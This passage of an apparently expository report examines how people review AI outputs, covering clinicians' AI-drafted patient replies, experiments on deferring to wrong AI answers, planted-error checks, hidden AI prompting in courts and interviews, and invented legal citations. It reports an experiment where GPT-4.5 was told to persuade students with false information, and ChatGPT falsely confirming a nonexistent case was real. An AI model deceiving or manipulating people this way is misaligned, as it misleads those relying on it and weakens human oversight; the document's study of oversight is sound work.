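Supporters of drafting can reply that tired doctors also make mistakes when they write their own messages, and that a late reply can harm a patient too. Patient messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high, according to Hu and colleagues, and clinicians often answer them outside working hours. If drafts save enough time, they may be worth some extra errors.

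This argument is sound in principle. Let *t* be the minutes a draft saves per message, *v* the good that a clinician does with a spare minute, and *h* the average harm from an erroneous reply. Let *m*₁ be the share of replies with an error when clinicians have drafts, and *m*₀ the share when they write alone. Drafts are worth having if

*t* × *v* > (*m*₁ − *m*₀) × *h*

Suppose drafts save 30 seconds a message and lead to five extra harmful errors in every 1,000 replies. Clinicians then save 500 minutes over those 1,000 replies, or 100 minutes for each extra error. That might be a good trade if the typical error is a misspelled drug name that the pharmacist will query, but not if it is a missed case of ketoacidosis.

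The argument so far lacks good evidence that *t* is above zero for patient messages. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing messages. In the trial that produced the knee-and-elbow draft, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes time savings across such studies as inconsistent. The case is stronger in customer support, where agents resolved more chats per hour and a wrong answer is less likely to be fatal.

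The clinicians in Garcia and colleagues' study reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, even though they saved no time. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page. If less exhausted doctors make fewer mistakes with their other patients, drafts could be worthwhile even if they save no time. A study would have to measure those mistakes to test this.

The most important missing number is the difference between *m*₁ and *m*₀. A hospital could estimate it by giving drafts to a random half of its clinicians. Independent doctors would check a sample of replies from both halves against the patients' records, without knowing which clinicians had drafts. The hospital would also have to count all the time clinicians spend on replies, including reading drafts they discard and answering patients who write back confused. It should repeat the check after some months,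 in case clinicians become less careful as they get used to the drafts.

Such a trial would have to be large, because harmful errors are presumably rare. If 1% of replies written without drafts contained a harmful error and 1.5% of those written with drafts did, researchers would need about 7,700 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some clinicians make many more errors than others. Finding enough messages would be easy, since English and colleagues' pilot alone generated more than 21,000 drafts. Checking the replies would be harder, taking about 500 hours of doctors' time at two minutes a reply.

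### Why checking differs between the two jobs

A Taobao agent typically has two or three chats open, with a customer waiting in each. Patients who message a doctor aren't waiting in the same way, so the doctor can open the patient's record or come back to the question later. Doctors therefore have time to think, which a shadower lacks, but a full inbox gives them a reason not to use it.

Doctors also know more than the support agents. The Taobao agents had been in the job for about four months on average, and many of them were probably wiser to follow the assistant than to trust their own judgement. Doctors train for years to recognise a blood clot, but most of those in the simulation still missed it, so knowing enough to catch an error doesn't ensure that a doctor will catch it.

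Agents and doctors can discard a draft only if they have time to write something better. If drafts speed up the work, a manager may raise the number of replies expected per hour, and staff who discard drafts would then fall behind. Employers can also remove the draft stage. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on Taobao in August 2024 in which an AI system handled some routine chats by itself and staff intervened where necessary. Service became faster with no material change in quality, but staff now had to notice when a conversation needed them instead of deciding whether each reply should go out.

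Feedback on mistakes may be the largest difference. Alibaba knows within three days whether a customer has come back with the same problem. The signal is crude because many customers return for reasons unrelated to the agent, but the company can look for patterns in millions of chats. A parent who receives wrong advice about ketoacidosis may take the child to an emergency department at another hospital. The doctor who sent the reply may hear about it weeks later or not at all, and in the meantime has no reason to check the next draft more carefully.

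## Laboratory tests: do people override a wrong AI answer?

The simulation with 20 doctors could measure a catch rate only because the researchers had planted the errors. Psychologists have since run similar tests on thousands of people. They decide beforehand which of the AI's answers will be wrong, so they can see whether people treat those answers differently from the right ones.

### Wrong answers to trick questions

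In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought. Most participants had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the puzzles. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation with both right and wrong answers.

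Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* gives a classic item from the test, which Shaw and Nave used in reworded form. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, and a faulty chatbot might justify it by explaining that 20 times as many widgets take 20 × 5 = 100 minutes. This sounds reasonable but ignores the extra machines. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes. A person who follows the chatbot answers "100", although checking it takes only simple arithmetic.

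In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they overrode about 20% of the wrong answers.

The 80% overstates how much people deferred, because some of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The group without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The figures for people with the chatbot include puzzles on which they never consulted it. If they did as well on those as the group without it, they solved only about 19% of the puzzles on which it gave them a wrong answer, about 27 percentage points fewer than they might have solved alone. The true difference may be smaller if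 weaker puzzle-solvers were more likely to ask for help.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. But the experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so a person who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, even though that person had reviewed the answer and missed the error rather than just relayed it.

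People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A manager who asks staff to flag only the AI answers they feel unsure about would probably miss many of the mistakes.

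People who override a wrong AI answer sometimes replace it with another wrong one. Across the experiments, people who had asked for help and received a wrong answer corrected it 19.7% of the time and rejected it but gave a wrong answer of their own 7.1% of the time. When they had only 30 seconds per puzzle, these rates were 6.2% and 13.8%.

### Talking people out of a right answer

The chatbot's wrong answers to these puzzles were ones that people find tempting even without its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people already have the right answer and feel sure of it. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then got an AI's advice on five of the questions and could change their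 answers.

The student had earlier answered the last of the five questions correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI always backed the wrong answer to this question. On the first four questions, it had been either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. Some had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

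| AI's record and form of advice | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong before, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right before, hint | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong before, hint | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI's track record made no significant difference. Students evidently could not use four bad arguments in a row as a reason to doubt the fifth. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the last question was one students were unsure about, and an AI that had been wrong four times still persuaded 89% of them.

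Feedback helped students resist an AI that had been consistently wrong, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from one that had been right. Among students who talked to the previously reliable AI, 67% of those who had received feedback gave up their right answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Each group had roughly 40 to 60 people, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. This is a problem for oversight, because a good AI system will also build a record of being right, and reviewers will learn of that record from honest feedback.

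The researchers instructed the AI in these experiments, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. An AI that was wrong only by mistake would probably persuade fewer people. Even so, Jones and colleagues found that students generally trusted the AI from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

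Reviewers who cannot tell whether an output is right can often refer it to someone else, but only if they recognise that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animated film. The researchers chose details that the language model they used almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

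In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. People also declined fewer questions when the AI's advice appeared automatically, 1% compared with 35% without the AI.

Film trivia is an extreme case, since participants could check the AI only against their own memories, and in some of the experiments a wrong answer carried no penalty. But software that drafts letters or recommends decisions also shows reviewers an answer before they have formed their own. If an organisation expects staff to escalate doubtful cases, they may escalate very few, because the AI's answer has removed their doubt.

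### People also reject good advice

People don't always defer to machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster, which they called algorithm aversion. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that in other tasks people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The newer results tend to support the second finding. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

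In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people missed more good advice by not asking for it than by rejecting it. They did not consult the chatbot on nearly half the puzzles. If they had always consulted it when it was set to be right, and followed it as often as they did when they asked, they would have solved about 93% of those puzzles instead of 71%. But they could not have known which puzzles those were, and some suspicion was reasonable because the chatbot was wrong half the time.

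People who have lost faith in a system reject its good answers along with its bad ones, so aversion is a poor substitute for judgement. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues found little sign that people can tell good answers from bad ones when they are unsure of the right answer. The AI persuaded students to accept 82% of the false answers it argued for and 76% of the true ones, which is not a significant difference. Feedback changed how much the students trusted the AI overall, but there is little evidence that they got better at spotting a bad argument.

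### Better on average, weaker as a safeguard

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be sensible. Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that if the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Their results support this. People whose chatbot was right half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without one. On these figures, even a chatbot that was right 40% of the time would have raised the average score slightly.

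A better AI makes the case for deference much stronger. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person alone answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 665 | 285 |
| **AI wrong** | 35 | 15 |

The person and the AI disagree on 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of them, or 89%. A person with no other clue about who is right gets the most answers right by deferring every time, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 95%.

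But all 50 of the AI's mistakes now get through. The person does much better with the AI than alone, but the two together do no better than the AI would by itself. Improving the AI makes this problem worse. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it is right in about 98% of its disagreements with the person, so a sensible person has even less reason to override it.

Deference is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible, but it defeats the purpose of a safeguard, which is useful only when the AI is wrong. In this example, the person could have flagged 35 of the 50 mistakes by reporting every disagreement. All 320 disagreements would then have needed a second opinion, including 285 where the AI was right. If a missed mistake does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongful override, even siding with the person in every disagreement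 would be better than deferring to the AI. Both approaches require the person to have an independent answer, because someone who has already adopted the AI's answer has no disagreement to report.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared teams of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). They usually did better than people alone, which is consistent with people gaining from the AI without adding much to it.

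Combinations of people and AI tended to do well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when they were worse. Clark (2024), in an essay also called *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, discusses a test of spotting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%, so people would have done better to defer to the AI more.

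Such averages do not measure how well people catch errors. In 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes, and people using it would make 310. Those people might have corrected 90 of the AI's mistakes and overturned 130 of its right answers, or corrected none and overturned 40. The group that corrected 90 could still be worth having if missing a fake review and flagging a real one do unequal harm. Most of the experiments also predate the widespread use of large language models. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI looked more promising for creating content, including with generative AI.

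### Rewards and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people check more carefully. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
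|---|---|---|
| Overrode a wrong answer after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Overrode a right answer after asking | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People overrode twice as many wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Signal detection theory measures this ability with *d*′, the difference between the two override rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On these figures, *d*′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

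This is the most encouraging result in these experiments, but when people asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they still followed it more than half the time. The rewards and feedback also helped them when they had no chatbot. A chatbot set to be wrong lowered their accuracy by about 12 percentage points without the rewards and feedback and by about 19 points with them, so bad advice did at least as much damage when people were trying harder.

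The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback, paying 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one. Among people with access to the AI, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, partly because they consulted it slightly less often. People with neither money nor AI still did much better, answering 28% correctly. The share of questions that people with the AI declined to answer stayed at about 1–2%, but it rose from 2% to 8% in a later experiment with a reminder before every question.

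The rewards are cheap, at no more than $1.40 a person in Shaw and Nave's experiment, not counting the lottery. Feedback is harder to provide, because someone has to know the right answer soon after the decision. Shaw and Nave could give it instantly because they had written the puzzles. A clinic could not do the same, because it would not need AI drafts if it already knew the right reply to every patient.

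### Answering first and forced pauses

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may help protect their independent judgement, but it is clearly not enough by itself. All the students in Jones and colleagues' study answered first, and many still abandoned an answer they had been almost certain of. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped, if at all.

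Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several such measures in 2021. People relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or request it than when they simply saw it with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most, so staff may look for ways around such designs. The measures also take time, since a ten-second pause before each of 200 decisions a day adds up to 33 minutes, and answering first can take longer.

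People's independent answers may be more useful if nobody asks them to reconcile those answers with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI systems gave more accurate results than either produced alone, because the two made different mistakes. Adding more AI systems may not have the same benefit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

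A hospital could use this approach for a random sample of cases, or only for the most dangerous ones. The doctor would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and a colleague would review the cases where the two differed. Each of these cases would require a full consultation, but the AI's answer could not influence the doctor's diagnosis.

### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations did not reliably help people in these studies, even though they let a reviewer inspect the reasoning as well as the answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people followed most of them. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 42% of students gave up a right answer after conversations in which the AI argued its case, compared with 17% after bare hints. Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments. An explanation may be more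 useful if it points to something the reviewer can check independently, such as a line in a patient's record, but checking each one takes time.

Warnings take almost no effort to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that, in a medical setting, people warned about an AI's biases and errors were less likely to pick up its bias. This fits poorly with the results of Jones and colleagues, who told their students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Warnings also failed to protect people who wrote with an opinionated assistant. A specific warning about a known fault may work better than a general reminder to be careful.

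Training has had modest effects even where no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers and sent them to peer reviewers. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training improved their performance only slightly. The doctors who checked AI drafts caught errors at a similar rate. Finished work is hard to check even when a person wrote it, so automation bias cannot be the whole reason that people miss an AI's mistakes.

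### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can also slip known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would give reviewers the prompt feedback that real cases usually lack. It might also give them more practice at finding errors, which are far rarer in real systems than in most laboratory experiments. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites AI-written clinical summaries that contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At the first rate, a reviewer would see invented material only about once in every 70 documents.

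The experiments described here used planted errors to measure people's judgement, but did not test whether planted errors improve it. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that they could, because students who had seen the AI fail were much harder to mislead. But the AI in that study had failed every time, and people who see too many planted errors may become suspicious of everything. An organisation that plants errors would therefore have to tell reviewers about the good outputs they rejected as well as the errors they missed.

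The extra work of planting errors is manageable. If planted errors make up 2% of the outputs, reviewers spend about 2% of their time on them, and experts have to write new ones that are hard to recognise as planted. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software must reliably remove it before it reaches a patient or customer. The organisation can then estimate its catch rate, the share of errors its reviewers catch. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of one third, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

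Some recent research on oversight counts only the errors that get through. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tests human checkpoints in social science research carried out by AI. Three experts judged the results of 280 runs. If the person in charge refuses to approve a study because of a design flaw, the run counts as a success, since the flawed study goes no further. That is a sensible way to credit a safeguard, but it leaves out sound studies that the person rejects by mistake.

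## Courts and job interviews: AI words presented as one's own

A support agent or doctor who relays an AI's answer does no harm if the answer is right. In a courtroom or a job interview, relaying can do harm even when the answer is right, because the questions are meant to find out what a particular person remembers, thinks or can do. If a witness repeats a true statement from an earpiece, the court doesn't learn what the witness remembers.

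### The defendant with an earpiece

In January 2023 Joshua Browder, chief executive of the New York start-up DoNotPay, announced that the company's AI would defend someone against a traffic ticket in court on 22 February. The defendant would wear an earpiece. Engadget's *Jail threats stop AI 'robot lawyer' from making its debut in court* quotes Browder as saying that the AI would "whisper in someone's ear exactly what to say". The defendant would have been an echoborg in a real hearing. Browder also offered $1 million to anyone who would argue a case before the US Supreme Court in the same way.

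He postponed the plan a few days later. He told NPR that several state bar associations had threatened the company and that one had said he could go to prison for six months. So nobody found out whether the judge would have noticed the arrangement or whether the AI's arguments were any good.

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint about DoNotPay's advertising, which had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether the program performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about its limits, and to stop claiming without evidence that the service could replace a professional. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according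 to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

There is a reasonable case for such help. Few people hire a lawyer over a traffic ticket, and a program might well do better than a nervous defendant alone. But a defendant who needs the program's legal knowledge can't tell when it gets the law wrong, and according to the FTC, no lawyer had checked its advice. The defendant does know what happened on the road. If the judge knew about the program and let the defendant read each suggestion before speaking, the defendant could at least leave out false statements about the facts.

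### Witnesses who borrow their answers

In January 2026 Laimonas Jakstys gave evidence at the High Court in London in a dispute over who owned a company. He spoke through an interpreter and paused for quite a while before answering. Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that the opposing barrister and the interpreter, who was sitting beside Jakstys, both heard interference coming from around him. He turned out to be wearing smart glasses, and the judge told him to take them off. A few questions later, a voice began speaking aloud from the phone in his jacket.

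Jakstys denied that anyone had been feeding him answers. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), he had called a contact saved as "abra kadabra" several times that day, and said it was his taxi driver. He also suggested that ChatGPT had produced the voice, but the judge did not believe him. She found that someone had coached him through the glasses, though she did not need to decide who, and she rejected all his evidence. She also found that other people had prepared his written statements. He had signed them as true, though they were in English, which he said he could not read.

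The words in this case apparently came from a person. A barrister quoted by Legal Futures predicts that next time they will come from an AI, and points out that text on a lens might not cause the interference that exposed Jakstys. The pauses alone might not have exposed Jakstys, since a witness who speaks through an interpreter has an innocent reason to pause.

Lawyers in the United States have had similar trouble with depositions, in which they question a witness under oath before trial, often by video. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a woman who was suing without a lawyer seemed to be reading from her screen as she answered. Berman (2026) reports that she admitted having ChatGPT open but would not say whether she was typing in the questions. She later told the judge that she was using it in place of a lawyer, to know when to object. The judge barred her from using AI or any other help to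 answer questions. In April 2026 the judge dismissed her case, but the reason was her repeated failure to hand over evidence (eDiscovery Today, *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed*, 2026).

In *Templeton v. Osceola*, another case Berman describes, the plaintiff had good reasons to give a deposition remotely. The court was more persuaded by the defendant's objection that it could not monitor the plaintiff's use of AI over a video link. The choice is understandable, but it burdens witnesses who are ill or live far away, including those who would never have used AI.

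Nobody knows how common such prompting is. Adam Unikowsky, an advocate who wants courts to let AI argue cases, told Law360 that lawyers can easily read AI answers during remote hearings. He also wrote that he guarantees some already do, which is plausible but unmeasured.

Judges notice AI use more quickly when the speaker is artificial as well as the words. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, representing himself before a New York appeals court, played a video in which an AI-generated man began to present his argument. The judges realised within seconds and stopped it (Fortune, 2025). Dewald then stood up and seemed to read out the script (Above the Law, 2025). The judges had objected to the avatar, but a person reading aloud is ordinary in court.

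New York's state courts banned smart glasses in July 2026, and Local Government Lawyer's *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals will have them* reports that courts in England and Wales confiscate Meta's glasses at the door. Both policies are meant to stop secret recording, but they also make it harder for people in court to relay an AI's words. Visitors to English courts may still bring in smartphones, though, and a ban at the door doesn't affect witnesses who testify remotely.

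### Rehearsing with an AI

A witness can also borrow an AI's words before the hearing. In *R v FGD* (2026), a Court of Appeal case about an English rape trial, the complainant's phone contained a summary of their account and 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare. The material came to light only because the complainant produced new screenshots partway through the trial and the judge ordered a full download of the phone.

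English law forbids coaching witnesses on the evidence. An honest witness may change the emphasis of their account without realising it, much as people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant changed their views. The trial judge decided that a fair trial had become impossible and halted the case.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2026 and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview years earlier, apparently long before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The jury could also read everything the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no full record. The court still said that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing their evidence with AI.

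The record helps only if the witness has kept it and someone finds it. Even then, it can't show which answers the complainant would have given anyway. In civil cases, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the rules in England and Wales, has considered making lawyers declare that AI did not generate the content of a witness statement, according to the law firm Dechert.

### Job interviews

Job candidates can use hidden help more easily than witnesses, because many interviews take place by video and no oath or judge deters them. In early 2025 Roy Lee, then a student at Columbia University, publicised Interview Coder, a program that showed answers to programming questions in a window that the interviewer could not see on a shared screen. He later founded Cluely, which offered similar live help for other kinds of conversation. Such tools can transcribe a question and display an answer within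 seconds, so candidates only have to read it out naturally.

Reliable detection rates are hard to find. In early 2024, interviewing.io, a company that sells practice interviews and so has an interest in the subject, reported a small test in which candidates secretly used ChatGPT to solve programming problems. No interviewer raised a concern about cheating in about 30 mock interviews. With so few interviews, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%, and the candidates had nothing to lose if caught. About three-quarters of candidates passed when the question came straight from a popular practice website, but only a quarter passed when the interviewer had written a new one. Newer models would probably do much better on the new questions.

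Suspicious interviewers may accuse the wrong people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates use hidden help, and interviewers suspect half of those 100 along with 10% of the honest candidates. They would suspect 50 cheats and 90 honest people. Candidates who look away to think or translate in their heads would be especially at risk. Laboratory results on echoborgs also suggest that listeners are poor at working out why someone sounds odd.

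Some employers have gone back to meeting candidates in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one round of interviews face to face. In-person interviews cost money and require time for travel, though an employer can limit them to finalists.

Other employers have changed what they test. In 2025 the design company Canva began expecting candidates for programming jobs to use AI in interviews, and Meta began trying out interviews that allowed it. This makes sense if the job also involves AI, because the interviewer can see whether a candidate checks the output. An interviewer could also supply an AI answer with a known error to test whether the candidate finds it. Such interviews would not suit a job that has to be done without AI, such as calming angry customers at a counter.

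### Six cases that did not exist

In written filings, AI has mainly caused trouble by inventing legal cases. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in New York, made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the case because he had sued too late.

Steven Schwartz, Mata's lawyer, wrote the reply. He used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that supported Mata's case, and at least six of the cases he cited did not exist. According to IBTimes UK, he later said that he had never used ChatGPT before and had not verified its output. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was.

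Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases, so he only relayed its contents. As a lawyer, he had the authority to stop the filing and the training to check it, and a few searches would have exposed the problem.

Avianca's lawyers did those searches, and two weeks later they told the court they could not find most of the cases. The judge also searched and found nothing, so in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca filed texts that ChatGPT had generated, including an opinion whose legal reasoning the judge later called gibberish. Schwartz did not tell the court about ChatGPT until late May. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and made clear that he would have seen things differently if they had owned up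 in March.

A reviewer can check whether a case exists in a few minutes, without judging whether the argument is sound. The nonexistent cases in *Mata* were therefore unusually easy to catch, far easier than ketoacidosis in a draft about a stomach bug, but the two lawyers missed them because neither tried to check.

### The signer's duty to check

The judge in *Mata* saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules require lawyers to ensure that what they file is accurate. In Goffman's terms, a lawyer who signs a filing becomes its principal, no matter who its author was.

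England's High Court set out the duty more fully in *Ayinde* (June 2025), which covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied, without checking, on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research.

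The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before they use it. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they must answer for the work of a trainee. The judges said guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure people follow it. They referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings or a referral to the police.

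Putting the duty on everyone who handles the text is sensible, because otherwise each person can assume that another has checked it. The duty is harder to apply when someone receives the text too late to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The leniency was kind to someone who behaved well, but it may encourage local lawyers to keep signing briefs they have had no time to read.

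### Why filings are easier to catch

Jakstys's coaching came to light by chance, through interference and a voice coming from a phone. Avianca's lawyers had the text in front of them, two weeks to test it, and a client who would gain if they found a fault. Live speech gives an opponent no such chance to detect borrowed words unless the speaker pauses too long, looks at a screen or has trouble with the equipment. Even a full transcript shows only what the witness said, and there is no database for checking a borrowed answer about what happened in a private room.

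However, live questioning can expose people who present AI writing as their own. In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, an expert witness used ChatGPT to produce a report and did not verify it, and the side that had hired him did not know. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), this came out only at his deposition. Someone who only signed a report may struggle to explain the reasoning behind its conclusions, unless they are being fed the answers.

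An opponent's check also depends on the opponent doing the work. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case in which both sides had used AI. Judges can pass on invented material too. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in Hannah Payne's case, and the database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that did not exist.

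### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

When *Mata* became news, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected that the story would deter many lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he later called naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The number of decisions it lists has tripled in less than a year.

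| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which also reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The last comes from Vaquill AI, a vendor that downloaded the list and found that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States. The database grew by roughly 35 to 40 decisions a week both before and after May, about three times the average for 2025. The problem grew sharply between 2025 and 2026, but the growth may since have levelled off.

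We cannot tell from these numbers whether sanctions work. The count of decisions is the product of three things: the number of filings people write with AI, the share of those that contain invented material, and the share of those that a court notices and writes about. If AI use tripled while lawyers halved the share of filings with invented material and courts caught twice the share of those filings, the count would still triple (3 × ½ × 2 = 3). Charlotin also adds older decisions as he learns of them, and a decision can come months after the filing. The count omits inventions that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

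Many of the people in the database are not lawyers, so they can't face professional discipline. Of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The list shows a financial penalty for nine of the lawyers, typically about $2,500, and for none of the people representing themselves, who mostly received warnings. That leniency seems fair, since people representing themselves often can't afford a lawyer or a legal database, but it means that fines on signers don't apply in more than half of these cases.

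The fines may also be too small to change how lawyers work. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and saves two hours by not checking a brief. A $2,500 fine outweighs the $600 saved only if the chance of being fined is above 24%. Other consequences can be much worse, including a damaged reputation or a referral to the bar. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations ended the case, and who then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI. But penalties deter only people who think they might be making a mistake, and Schwartz apparently believed his cases were real.

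Knowing about the risk is not enough either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

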